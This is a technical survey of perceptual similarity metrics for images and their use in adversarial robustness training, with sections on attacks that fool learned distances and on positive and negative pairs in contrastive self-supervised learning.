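The cosine similarity (sim) of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) uses $\sqrt{1-\text{sim}}$ as the distance. Without the square root, the distance between two embeddings can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For embeddings at 0°, 30° and 60°, 1 − sim is 0.13 for each neighbouring pair, or 0.26 in total, but 0.5 for the outer pair.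 Even with the square root, two different images can be at distance zero, because the encoder may give them embeddings with the same direction.

DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds training on human choices. As Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) describe it in *LipSim*, DreamSim joins the embeddings of DINO and two versions of CLIP into one long vector and takes d = 1 − sim. The training collection, NIGHTS, consists of artificial images in groups of three: a reference x, two variations $x_0$ and $x_1$, and a label for the variation that people found more similar to x. If they chose $x_1$, the loss is

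$$\max\big(0,\; m - [d(x,x_0) - d(x,x_1)]\big)$$

with a margin m of 0.05. Distances of 0.40 and 0.30 give no loss, because the variation that people chose is closer by more than the margin. Distances of 0.40 and 0.38 give a loss of 0.03, so training pushes them further apart. According to Croce and colleagues, this training raised agreement with people's choices on the NIGHTS test images from 90.8% to 96.2%.

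These distances capture different kinds of sameness:

| Distance | What it compares | Human judgements | Images that should come out close |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | None | A picture and a slightly degraded copy |
| LPIPS | Activations at matching positions | Optional, on distorted patches | A picture and an altered copy |
| CLIP or DINO similarity | One embedding per image | None | Pictures with similar content |
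| DreamSim | Three joined embeddings | Choices between variations | Pictures with similar content and arrangement |

In *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) distinguish perceptual from semantic similarity. They call two images perceptually similar when both portray the same content and one is a modified version of the other, and semantically similar when they contain similar content. LPIPS is meant to measure perceptual similarity but uses a classifier's features. Seidler and colleagues object that a classifier learns to ignore some changes and that no one knows which ones.

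DreamSim lies between the two kinds. It learns from people's choices among the variations in NIGHTS, which differ in pose, perspective, foreground colour, object shape and number of items, so it learns to treat a change of pose as a difference. None of the four distances is designed specifically to recognise an individual subject.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the pixel ball of adversarial training with a set bounded by LPIPS:

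$$d(\tilde x,x) = \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the altered image and φ(x) is the list of all normalised activations, without the weights from human judgements. Ideally, a single radius would admit pixel noise, warps and colour changes that people find about equally hard to notice. Training would then cover many hand-written sets of alterations, as well as alterations nobody has thought of.

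Projecting an image onto the set of allowed images is difficult when a neural network computes the distance. One could scale down the difference between two images' activations, as one does with pixels for an L2 ball, but usually no image has exactly the resulting activations. The allowed set is also irregular and non-convex, so an image halfway between two allowed images may lie outside it, and there is no simple formula for the nearest allowed image.

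Choosing a step is harder too. If J is the matrix that tells how each activation responds to each pixel value, a small change δ has an LPIPS size of about $\|J\delta\|_2$. Laidlaw and colleagues derive the best step of size η for a loss gradient g:

$$\delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|(J^+)^\top g\|_2}$$

where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse of J. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ has 150,528 rows and as many columns, or about 23 billion entries. The method therefore approximates both the step and the projection.

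A second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), avoids projection during the search by turning the limit into a penalty. It looks for an image that maximises

$$L(f(\tilde x), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(\tilde x,x) - \epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the set and grows in proportion to the excess distance outside it, at a rate set by λ. The attack adjusts λ as it runs, because too small a value lets the image leave the set and too large a value keeps the search from making progress. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version without this adjustment or a final projection. It sometimes produces images beyond the radius, which they accept in training but not in a test. With this version, perceptual training takes only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training.

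One version of the distance uses a separate, fixed AlexNet. The other, called "self-bounded", uses the network being trained, so the perturbation set changes as the network learns. The self-bounded version still works to some extent in the experiments, although it seems circular to measure similarity with the same classifier that is being trained.

### The test with people

To check whether LPIPS reflects what people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues ran a same-or-different test with ImageNet photographs. Participants saw the original and an altered copy for one second each, in random order, with a quarter-second blank between them. The study covered seven attacks, including pixel noise, warps, recolouring and the two perceptual attacks, each at three strengths. Participants gave about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so careless answers were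 rare.

For AlexNet, the correlation between average LPIPS distance and the share of "different" answers was 0.94. LPIPS with an untrained network also correlated better with people's answers than L2 did. These results are much stronger evidence for LPIPS than Sen and colleagues found for any pixel norm, and they cover warps and colour changes.

The figure of 0.94 is based on averages for whole attacks, not individual images, so it does not measure how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular pair. The participants judged only whether the images differed, not whether the label had changed. Later attacks searched for images on which LPIPS and human judgments differ, but this experiment did not.

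### Wider robustness at a price

Laidlaw and colleagues trained and attacked ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10. "All four" is the share of images that a network labelled correctly under every one of four attacks: L-infinity at 8/255, L2 at 1, warping and recolouring. The last column shows accuracy under LPA at an LPIPS radius of 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
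|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

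Compared with L-infinity training, LPIPS training with AlexNet raised accuracy under all four attacks together from 1.0% to 27.8%. However, it lowered accuracy under the L-infinity attack from 49.0% to 28.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 86.8% to 71.6%. The better network depends on whether an attacker is likely to stay within the L-infinity ball.

Training on the worst of the four attacks achieved 21.4%, almost the same as the self-bounded version's 21.9%, with slightly better accuracy on unaltered images. But it included all four attacks in training and took about four times as long. The AlexNet version withstood warping better than a network trained specifically against warping, which achieved 53.9%.

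The trade-off was more favourable on a hundred ImageNet classes. The AlexNet version labelled 75.7% of unaltered images correctly, about the same as an L2-trained network (75.3%), and both had 41.0% accuracy under the L2 attack. Under five attacks together, the AlexNet version reached 25.5% and the L2-trained network 12.3%. The self-bounded version did best under the five attacks, at 32.5%, and labelled 72.6% of unaltered images correctly.

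Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to LPIPS giving similar distances to attacks that people find similarly noticeable. Lp distances vary so much between attack types that a pixel ball containing all the attacks would have to be huge.

Still, the perceptual attack, LPA, reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% and that of the best ImageNet network to 2.4%. A network that resists the four familiar attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to others within the same LPIPS radius. Some failures could also come from images whose true label had changed, but the study did not collect new labels to check.

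*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* presents a classifier whose label for an image is guaranteed not to change within a certain LPIPS radius. The classifier stores learned prototypes and gives a new image the label of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the right class is 0.5 away and the nearest prototype of any other class is 0.9 away, changing the image by an LPIPS distance of less than (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 cannot change its label. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's guaranteed accuracy was higher than the accuracy under attack that Laidlaw and colleagues had reported, and its accuracy on unaltered images was also higher. Some images that people cannot tell from the original may lie outside the radius, where the guarantee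 does not apply.

### Newer distances in 2025 and 2026

*DASH* (2025) combines the results of several Lp-based attacks and replaces the Lp budget with measures such as SSIM and LPIPS. Its success rate was 20.63% higher than that of AdvAD, a leading perceptual attack, and its images scored better on visual quality. The paper notes that few methods deal specifically with adversarial examples that match human perception.

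SUSS, by Seidler and colleagues, is closer to a pixel distance. For each image, a network predicts a bell-shaped probability distribution over nearby images, representing the small shifts, rotations and colour changes that people would tolerate. An altered copy scores well if it is probable under that distribution. In effect, SUSS weights the pixel difference between two images differently for every image, using the local pattern around each pixel.

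For a fixed original, the images above a given SUSS score form an ellipsoid, which should make projection easier than for LPIPS. However, because an ellipsoid is convex, one that contains the striped image and its shifted copy must also contain the grey square halfway between them. Seidler and colleagues tested SUSS against human judgements and as a training loss for image processing.

*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, October 2026) introduced the Jacobian Lens Distance, which is built on an unmodified DINOv2 encoder. The encoder's early layers preserve local detail but react to many changes that do not matter, while its late layers have lost much of the detail. JLD therefore compares early features, but only along the directions that most affect the encoder's final output. Finding these directions took 35 seconds and 100 unlabelled images. The method used human ratings only to choose among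 settings.

Saini and colleagues also compared pairs of distorted pictures with equal pixel error. Pixel error matched people's preferences in 51.1% of cases, about the same as chance, while JLD matched them in 79.9%. JLD was also more stable than older learned distances. When they doubled the resolution of the pictures, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.757 to 0.661 for one version of LPIPS, but only from 0.850 to 0.845 for the main part of JLD.

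These are good reasons to use JLD for judging compression and restoration. Robustness training requires more of a distance, because an attacker will look for changes that the distance ignores. Saini and colleagues calculate that, for very small changes, at least 89% of the possible directions of pixel change leave the main part of JLD the same. People may also be unable to see changes in many of these directions. But if they can see changes in some of them, a set of allowed changes bounded only by the main part of JLD would include those changes.

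### Tiny changes that overturn a learned distance

Like a pixel distance, a learned distance can put two images that look alike far apart, or two that look different close together.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested for the first failure. They used 12,227 cases from the collection of Zhang and colleagues in which every human judge had chosen the same distorted copy as closer to the original. They altered that copy slightly until its computed distance from the original exceeded the other copy's. The alterations were too small for people to notice, yet every distance in the study, old or new, was vulnerable to them. Changes that reversed the ranking by LPIPS, made by warping the image and altering its pixels, often reversed the rankings by other distances too. An attacker therefore does not always need access to the distance under attack.

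DreamSim is more accurate on unaltered images but no more robust. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgments on 96.16% of NIGHTS examples. Agreement fell to 46.27% when they altered the reference image with changes of L2 norm 0.5, and to 0.93% with changes of norm 2. A change of norm 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, shifts each pixel value by only a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. In another test, on 500 ImageNet photographs, changes of L2 norm 1 moved images an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals, a distance that can also separate two clearly different pictures.

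Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (*R-LPIPS*, 2023) found the same weakness in LPIPS. With pixel changes inside an L-infinity limit of 0.05, they could push nearly every ImageNet test photograph they tried more than 0.5 from the original in LPIPS distance. The altered photographs fall outside a perturbation set of LPIPS radius 0.5, although their pixels have hardly changed. This is a serious gap in perceptual training, because the set was meant to include every change that people cannot notice.

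Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks of Laidlaw and colleagues, using their own hardened version of LPIPS to limit the change. At a radius of 0.5, the networks' accuracy fell to between 0% and 4.3%, compared with 2.1% to 26.6% when ordinary LPIPS set the limit. But the hardened version gives much smaller values to some changes, so the same radius may allow a larger set of changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues show examples in which the changes are invisible, but a fair comparison of the two radii would require a study with people.

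### Nearly blank images that match a target

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, demonstrate the opposite failure. They started with white images and changed less than 1% of the colour values on average, which left scattered coloured specks and nothing a person could recognise. Each image was meant to match one target, such as the caption "a photo of a irish water spaniel". The encoder then ranked 1,000 possible targets by their similarity to the image.

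CLIP ranked the intended ImageNet caption first for 94.1% of the images and the intended caption from Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs, first for 87.6%. For DINOv3, a newer encoder trained without captions, each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of one class. DINOv3 ranked the intended target first for 85.8% of the images. Results for images with the same number of randomly chosen specks stayed near chance.

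The nearly blank images often had higher similarity scores than real ones. Their average cosine similarity to the ImageNet captions in CLIP was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class and 0.18 for a blank canvas. In a medical version of CLIP, images without any anatomy matched radiology reports better than the corresponding X-rays did (0.51 against 0.41).

If a set relied only on such a similarity and its radius were loose enough, training would require the network to label a white canvas "spaniel". A tight radius around one photograph might exclude the canvas. This is because the main experiments matched images to captions and class averages, and real photographs also scored well below 1 on both. The images worked less well after transformations or with a different encoder, so comparing several encoders could expose many of them. LPIPS should be harder to fool this way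 because it compares early activations at each position, and these differ greatly between a blank canvas and a dog.

Blending one of the nearly blank images with a real photograph of its target often lowered the similarity before raising it again. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these images lie in isolated pockets far from natural photographs. Tests that use only photographs would not find such pockets, even if the similarity closely matched human judgement on those photographs.

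### Making the distances robust

In 2019, Markus Kettunen and colleagues proposed an early remedy that averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the images. Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because earlier defences that combined several models had failed against stronger attacks.

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to the distance itself. It is trained to predict which of two distorted patches people judged closer to the original, even when an attack alters one of the two within an L-infinity or L2 limit. On patches distorted by neural networks, an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on one patch reduced ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4%. R-LPIPS trained against L-infinity attacks had 74.8% agreement under the same attack and 83.0% without it.

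LipSim provides a guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues built it from layers that cannot enlarge a difference, so a pixel change of L2 size 0.1 can move the embedding by at most 0.1. They first trained the network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then trained it on NIGHTS. For a reference x, variations $x_0$ and $x_1$, and an embedding f of length 1, the choice between the variations cannot change within an L2 radius of

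$$R = \frac{|d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)|}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

If the two distances are 0.5 and 0.3 and the embeddings of the variations are 0.8 apart, R is 0.25. In practice the guarantees are small. The version that agreed with people on 85.58% of unaltered examples was guaranteed to agree with them on 62.88% at radius 0.14 and 11.18% at radius 0.42. It did better when tested against an attack of L2 size 2, agreeing with people on 72.20% of examples.

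Croce and colleagues hardened the encoder before using it as a distance. One of their methods, FARE, trains a copy φ of the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The new encoder must therefore give each altered image roughly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one, which requires no labels. Another method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match each altered image to the correct ImageNet class name. Both methods use ε = 4/255. The next table shows how well the models agreed with people in tests on NIGHTS. "Robust CLIP" is the version trained with TeCoA.

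| Distance | Hardened against | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | – | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| CLIP | – | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | L-infinity | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | L2 | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | L-infinity | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on NIGHTS | L-infinity | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

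Adversarial training raised the encoder's agreement with human choices on unaltered images from 87.2% to 92.3%, before the encoder was trained on any such choices. This is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and these encoders did become worse at ordinary classification. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that are meaningless to people. Robustness was much weaker on the small distorted patches of Zhang and colleagues, where the L-infinity attack reduced agreement from 74.1% to 26.8%.

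They also used the distances to sort photographs by finding the most similar labelled example. An encoder hardened with FARE recognised 88.6% of harmless photographs, but only 78.4% after further training on NIGHTS. Matching people's choices on pose, colour and arrangement thus made the distance worse at recognising the general kind of content.

Robustness training can thus make an encoder's similarity more human-like, but it is less certain that a more human-like encoder is more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, January 2026) compared 144 vision models on 105 benchmarks, most of which measure likeness to human behaviour or to activity in the primate brain. The average score for human-like behaviour explained 6% of the variation in robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.25/255, and practically none at 1/255. Some individual benchmarks, especially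 those on texture and shape, predicted robustness better. A distance therefore still needs to be tested under attack, even if its encoder matches human vision well on average.

All the hardened distances in the table still depend on a pixel norm. R-LPIPS and the robust CLIP encoders are trained to be insensitive to changes within an L-infinity ball, and LipSim's guarantee applies within an L2 ball. The training relies on the usual assumption that small pixel changes within these balls don't alter an image's meaning. If a change within the ball does replace a small object, the distance becomes insensitive to that replacement too.

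This dependence is fairly mild at small radii. An L-infinity change of 4/255 is half the radius at which Bartoldson and colleagues found changed labels on CIFAR-10, and should rarely alter what a larger photograph shows. LipSim's guarantee constrains the distance even less. A cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the guarantee has no effect on a pair such as the goldfinch and the pineapple, whose L2 distance is 19.

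It has no effect on the brighter goldfinch either, at an L2 distance of about 39. The pixel norm makes the learned distance stable near each photograph, but whether that distance stays small for larger harmless changes depends on what the encoder learned elsewhere. The attacks in the table do not test this, because any warps, shifts or lighting changes they contain fit inside a small pixel ball.

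## Positive pairs in contrastive training

Contrastive training teaches an encoder which changes to ignore by using positive pairs, which are pairs of images treated as the same. Two images usually form a positive pair if they come from the same photograph, a rule that doesn't use a distance or radius.

### The contrastive loss

The usual loss, InfoNCE, compares one image, the anchor, with its partner and with a number of other images, the negatives. If z is the anchor's embedding, $z^+$ the partner's and $z_k^-$ those of the negatives, the loss is

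$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{\text{sim}(z,z_k^-)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the anchor's similarity is 0.8 to its partner and 0.3 and 0.1 to two negatives. Dividing each similarity by τ and exponentiating gives 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22. The partner's share of the total is 62%, and the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.48. If an attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.2, the partner's share falls to 33% and the loss rises to about 1.11. If the attack also raises the similarity to the first negative from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss reaches 1.40.

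The contrastive loss is an ordinary classification loss in which every image is its own class. The negatives prevent a trivial solution in which the encoder brings every positive pair together by giving all images the same embedding.

According to Purushwalkam and Gupta's *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020), most successful methods make the pairs by cropping an image to a random region covering between 20% and 100% of it, flipping it horizontally, varying its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, sometimes turning it grey, and blurring it. SimCLR (Chen et al., 2020), a widely used method, uses the other images in the training batch as negatives. To measure what an encoder has learned, researchers usually freeze it and train a linear classifier on its output for labelled images.

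Contrastive training therefore includes shifts and changes of colour, which pixel balls mostly leave out. But these changes are random, and training on them gives almost no protection against an attack that searches for the worst change. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attacked an ordinary SimCLR network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 0.6%.

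### Searching for a difficult partner

Kim and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called RoCL (robust contrastive learning). For each image x, it works as follows:

1. Make two random versions, t(x) and t'(x), by cropping and recolouring.
2. Search the pixel ball of radius 8/255 around t(x) for an image with a high contrastive loss, one that the encoder no longer matches with t'(x) and confuses with other photographs.
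3. Treat the image that the search finds as a second partner of t(x), alongside t'(x).
4. Add a further loss term with the altered image as the anchor and t'(x) as its partner.
5. Update the encoder to lower the total loss.

RoCL uses no labels. It treats crops as the same if they come from the same image, and it treats an altered copy as the same if it stays within a small pixel distance of the image it was made from. RoCL therefore has the same problem with small objects as other methods that rely on a limit on pixel distance.

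The negatives also matter in the search. When Kim and colleagues searched only for low cosine similarity to the partner, robust accuracy was 9.3%, compared with 40.3% for the full contrastive loss. Searching for a large squared distance instead gave 40.1%, so the poor result seems specific to cosine similarity. Kim and colleagues do not explain why.

Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, use a similar search to get better embeddings for ordinary images, and say that robustness to attacks is not their goal. Their method, CLAE, alters one crop of each image in a batch, all together in a single gradient step. Each altered image forms a positive pair with its own original and a negative pair with every other image in the batch. The step is therefore meant to make positive pairs hard to match and different photographs hard to separate. CLAE then adds the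 loss on these pairs to the ordinary contrastive loss. It improved all three contrastive methods they tried it on.

### Robust accuracy without labels

RoCL's results in 2020 were close to those of adversarial training with labels. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each small network labelled correctly. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with labels. The adversarially trained networks were trained only against L-infinity attacks. The attack in the last column is one they had not been trained against, and it limits the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm).

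| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.3% | 0.6% | 25.8% |
| RoCL | 83.7% | 40.3% | 76.2% |
| RoCL, linear classifier also trained on attacks | 80.4% | 47.7% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial training with labels | 81.6% | 44.5% | 55.7% |
| TRADES | 77.0% | 48.0% | 53.8% |

The figures for unfamiliar attacks may overstate RoCL's robustness. When the L2 radius doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, RoCL's accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 63.8%, while the accuracy of adversarial training with labels fell from 72.3% to 59.3%. RoCL's small drop may mean that the attack failed to find the worst-case images.

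Later tests disagreed on the L-infinity result. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, measured 40.8% for RoCL under AutoAttack, which supports it. Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR adversarially in much the same way and, with a robust linear classifier, obtained only 16.8% under PGD and 12.6% under AutoAttack. Differences in set-up probably explain part of this gap, because a form of adversarial training with labels that needs less computation also reached only 16% to 24% in their experiments, well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017.

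Ghofrani and Jamshidi got better results from more crops. Their preferred method takes 16 crops of each image, attacks each one separately, and pulls all their embeddings towards the average. It uses no negative pairs, and a second loss term keeps the embeddings from collapsing to a single point. Robust accuracy under PGD was 28.5% after 30 passes through the data, compared with 16.8% for SimCLR after 500, and a faster variant reached 37.5%. Their AutoAttack figures are less reliable. For one network they report 23.9% at radius 4/255 and 26.6% at 8/255, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. All of these results are far below the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with labels and far more computation.

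Most encoders in use have had no adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven encoders trained on ImageNet without labels with one trained on its labels. Averaged over many attacks, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 40.5% for the contrastive encoder MoCo v3, from 68.9% to 32.1% for SimCLR, and from 76.1% to 34.5% for the encoder trained with labels. When the task was to outline objects instead of naming them, attacks cut every model's score by roughly three quarters.

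Averaging over weak and strong attacks can make an encoder look safer than it is. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues found that PGD with changes of just 1/255 reduced SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy to 0.2% and that a network trained with labels fell to 0.7%. The accuracy of DINO, which trains without negatives and had a different architecture, fell to 14.1%.

Attacks on an encoder can also harm several applications at once. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) changes images to disrupt the output of DINOv2 rather than any one task. It reports that these changes degrade several tasks together, whereas changes aimed at one task often leave the others working. *Dithering Defense* (2026) notes that adversarial training is hard to apply to some vision-language models because they keep their image encoder frozen, and replacing it with a hardened one would mean retraining the whole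 system. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) states that earlier defences all improved robustness but reduced performance on new data.

Newer encoders have improved greatly on another kind of test, which uses difficult images but does not search for the most harmful change to each one. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, on artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, a linear classifier on its encoder scored 10 percentage points higher than earlier encoders trained without labels. On objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored 13 points higher than DINOv2.

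### Penalising different outputs

Two older methods also ask for similar outputs from an image and its altered copy, but without negatives. Stephan Zheng and colleagues introduced stability training in 2016. It keeps the ordinary loss on the original image and adds a penalty:

$$L(x,y) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here x' is the image x with random noise added, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The first term trains the network to label x correctly, and the second trains it to give x' a similar output.

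Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed logit pairing in 2018. It applies the penalty to the logits, the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. In the adversarial version, PGD produces the altered copy. If a two-class network gives the original image logits of 3 and 1 and the altered copy logits of 1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 4 + 1 = 5. The method at first seemed to work well on ImageNet, but Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye soon reduced the accuracy of a network trained with it to 0.6%, with image changes within the limits its designers had set.

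Pairing can still work despite that failure. TRADES also penalises the difference between a network's outputs for an image and its altered copy, and it had the highest accuracy under the L-infinity attack in the table above. The search that supplies the altered copies limits how well the penalty works, because training does not correct the network's errors on changes that the search misses.

FARE applies the same penalty to embeddings and needs no negatives, because the frozen original encoder prevents collapse. Croce and colleagues applied FARE to DINO and DINOv2 as well as CLIP, and the two DINO models then matched people's judgements of similarity more closely. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses the penalty to make an image detector more robust and reports little loss of performance on unaltered images. *LORE* (2025) adds a parameter that controls how much ordinary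 performance can be traded for robustness during training.

The penalty can also make encoders less sensitive to details that may matter. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders are much less sensitive to small variations in pixel values.

### Two crops, two objects

When a photograph contains several objects, two crops of it may not show the same one. One crop of a living room may show a couch and another a refrigerator. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of these crops together anyway, which makes them a false positive pair. Purushwalkam and Gupta suspected that contrastive methods work well mainly because ImageNet photographs tend to have one large object in the middle, so most crops include part of it.

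To test this, they trained MoCo v2, a contrastive method, on three collections of similar size: 118,000 COCO photographs of everyday scenes with several objects, 118,000 single objects cut out of those photographs, and a tenth of ImageNet. They then trained classifiers on the embeddings and tested them on Pascal, another photograph collection, once with whole photographs and once with single objects cut out. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a classifier does better at ranking images that contain a class above those that do not.

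| Training images | Whole photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

Training on whole scenes gave the best score on whole scenes and the worst on single objects. An encoder that confuses couches with televisions can still do well on whole scenes, because the two often appear together and the room is also a clue, while an image of a single object has few such clues.

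The cut-out objects may also have helped because they resembled the test images. Purushwalkam and Gupta checked this by testing on whole photographs that contained a table or a chair but not both. The encoder trained on cut-out objects still led, 74.9 to 73.6. That supports their explanation, but the lead is much smaller than the 3.4 points in the table, so the resemblance may account for some of those 3.4 points.

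They also measured how consistently an encoder's individual units respond when an image changes. MoCo v2 trained on ImageNet scored higher than a network trained with labels when part of an object was hidden (84.2 against 80.9), but lower when the viewpoint changed (85.2 against 89.5). This fits the way the pairs are made, since a crop can hide part of a dog but cannot show it from behind. The viewpoint score of an encoder trained on video frames rose from 81.6 to 85.0 when they took pairs from different moments of a video and tracked each object between them.

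Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* that methods that learn from random crops did much worse than training with labels on photographs containing many objects. They selected 212,753 images with about twelve objects each. Training with labels reached a mean average precision of 66.3, and the four random-crop methods scored 16.3 points lower on average. On ImageNet the same methods trailed by 8.5 points, but that gap was measured in accuracy, so the two are only roughly comparable.

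When Mishra and colleagues took random crops inside the true bounding boxes of single objects, MoCo v2 scored 45.3, lower than the 49.8 it had reached with crops of the whole scene. Their object-aware method keeps some of the surroundings. A program that needs no labels proposes a box around a likely object. One crop comes from that box and the other from a slightly larger box, usually extended by 10% of the image size. This raised the score to 58.6, closing about half of the gap to training with labels. On ImageNet, where most crops already contain the object, the method added only half a point.

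*Crafting Better Contrastive Views for Siamese Representation Learning* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the encoder's activations, which are strongest where the object is, to find the region containing it. Each crop must be centred in that region. Because such crops overlap heavily and make easy pairs, the method also pushes their centres towards the region's edges. It gained 0.4 to 2 percentage points on four collections whose images mostly show one object.

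All three studies tested ordinary accuracy, and none attacked the encoders. They show that false positives make embeddings less useful on crowded scenes, but not how much false positives affect robustness.

### Two photographs of one thing

The opposite error arises because every other photograph in the batch is a negative, even if it shows the same dog. Suppose the negative with similarity 0.3 in the earlier example is a second photograph of the anchor's dog. If the encoder recognised the dog and gave this photograph a similarity of 0.8, the same as the positive, the loss would rise from 0.48 to 0.81. The loss therefore penalises the encoder for recognising the subject. Leaving that photograph out of the sum would reduce the loss to 0.22.

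Most research on such false negatives defines them by class rather than by individual, which makes them common. In a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images with two versions of each, an anchor has 510 negatives, and about 51 of them belong to its own class. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, an anchor in a batch of 4,096 images has 8,190 negatives, and about 8 of them belong to its class.

In *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) look for false negatives without using labels. They make eight extra crops of the anchor's photograph and compare every negative with all of them, because a negative that shows a dog's face may resemble one of these crops more than it resembles the anchor. They treat the negatives with the highest similarity to any of the crops as likely false negatives. Training can then drop these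 from the sum or use them as additional positives.

On ImageNet, dropping suspected false negatives, meaning negatives that seemed to share the anchor's class, raised SimCLR's accuracy from 66.4% to 67.4%. Treating them as positives raised it to 68.2%. By the end of training, about 40% of the suspected images shared the anchor's class, far more than the 0.1% expected from guessing, but treating the rest as positives turned many true negatives into false positives. Combined with extra crops as positives, the method gained 4.0 points over SimCLR. Using the true class labels to cancel false negatives gained 8.2 points.

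Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues connect false negatives to robustness. If training pushes the embedding of every image away from every other, the embeddings spread out evenly, and images of one class no longer form a compact group. More images then lie near a border between classes, where a small change is enough to move them across. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the distance within a class for a contrastive encoder trained without labels, and 1.98 times for one trained with labels. Under AutoAttack with changes of 1/255, the encoder trained without labels had 13.7% accuracy and the one trained with labels had 24.3%.

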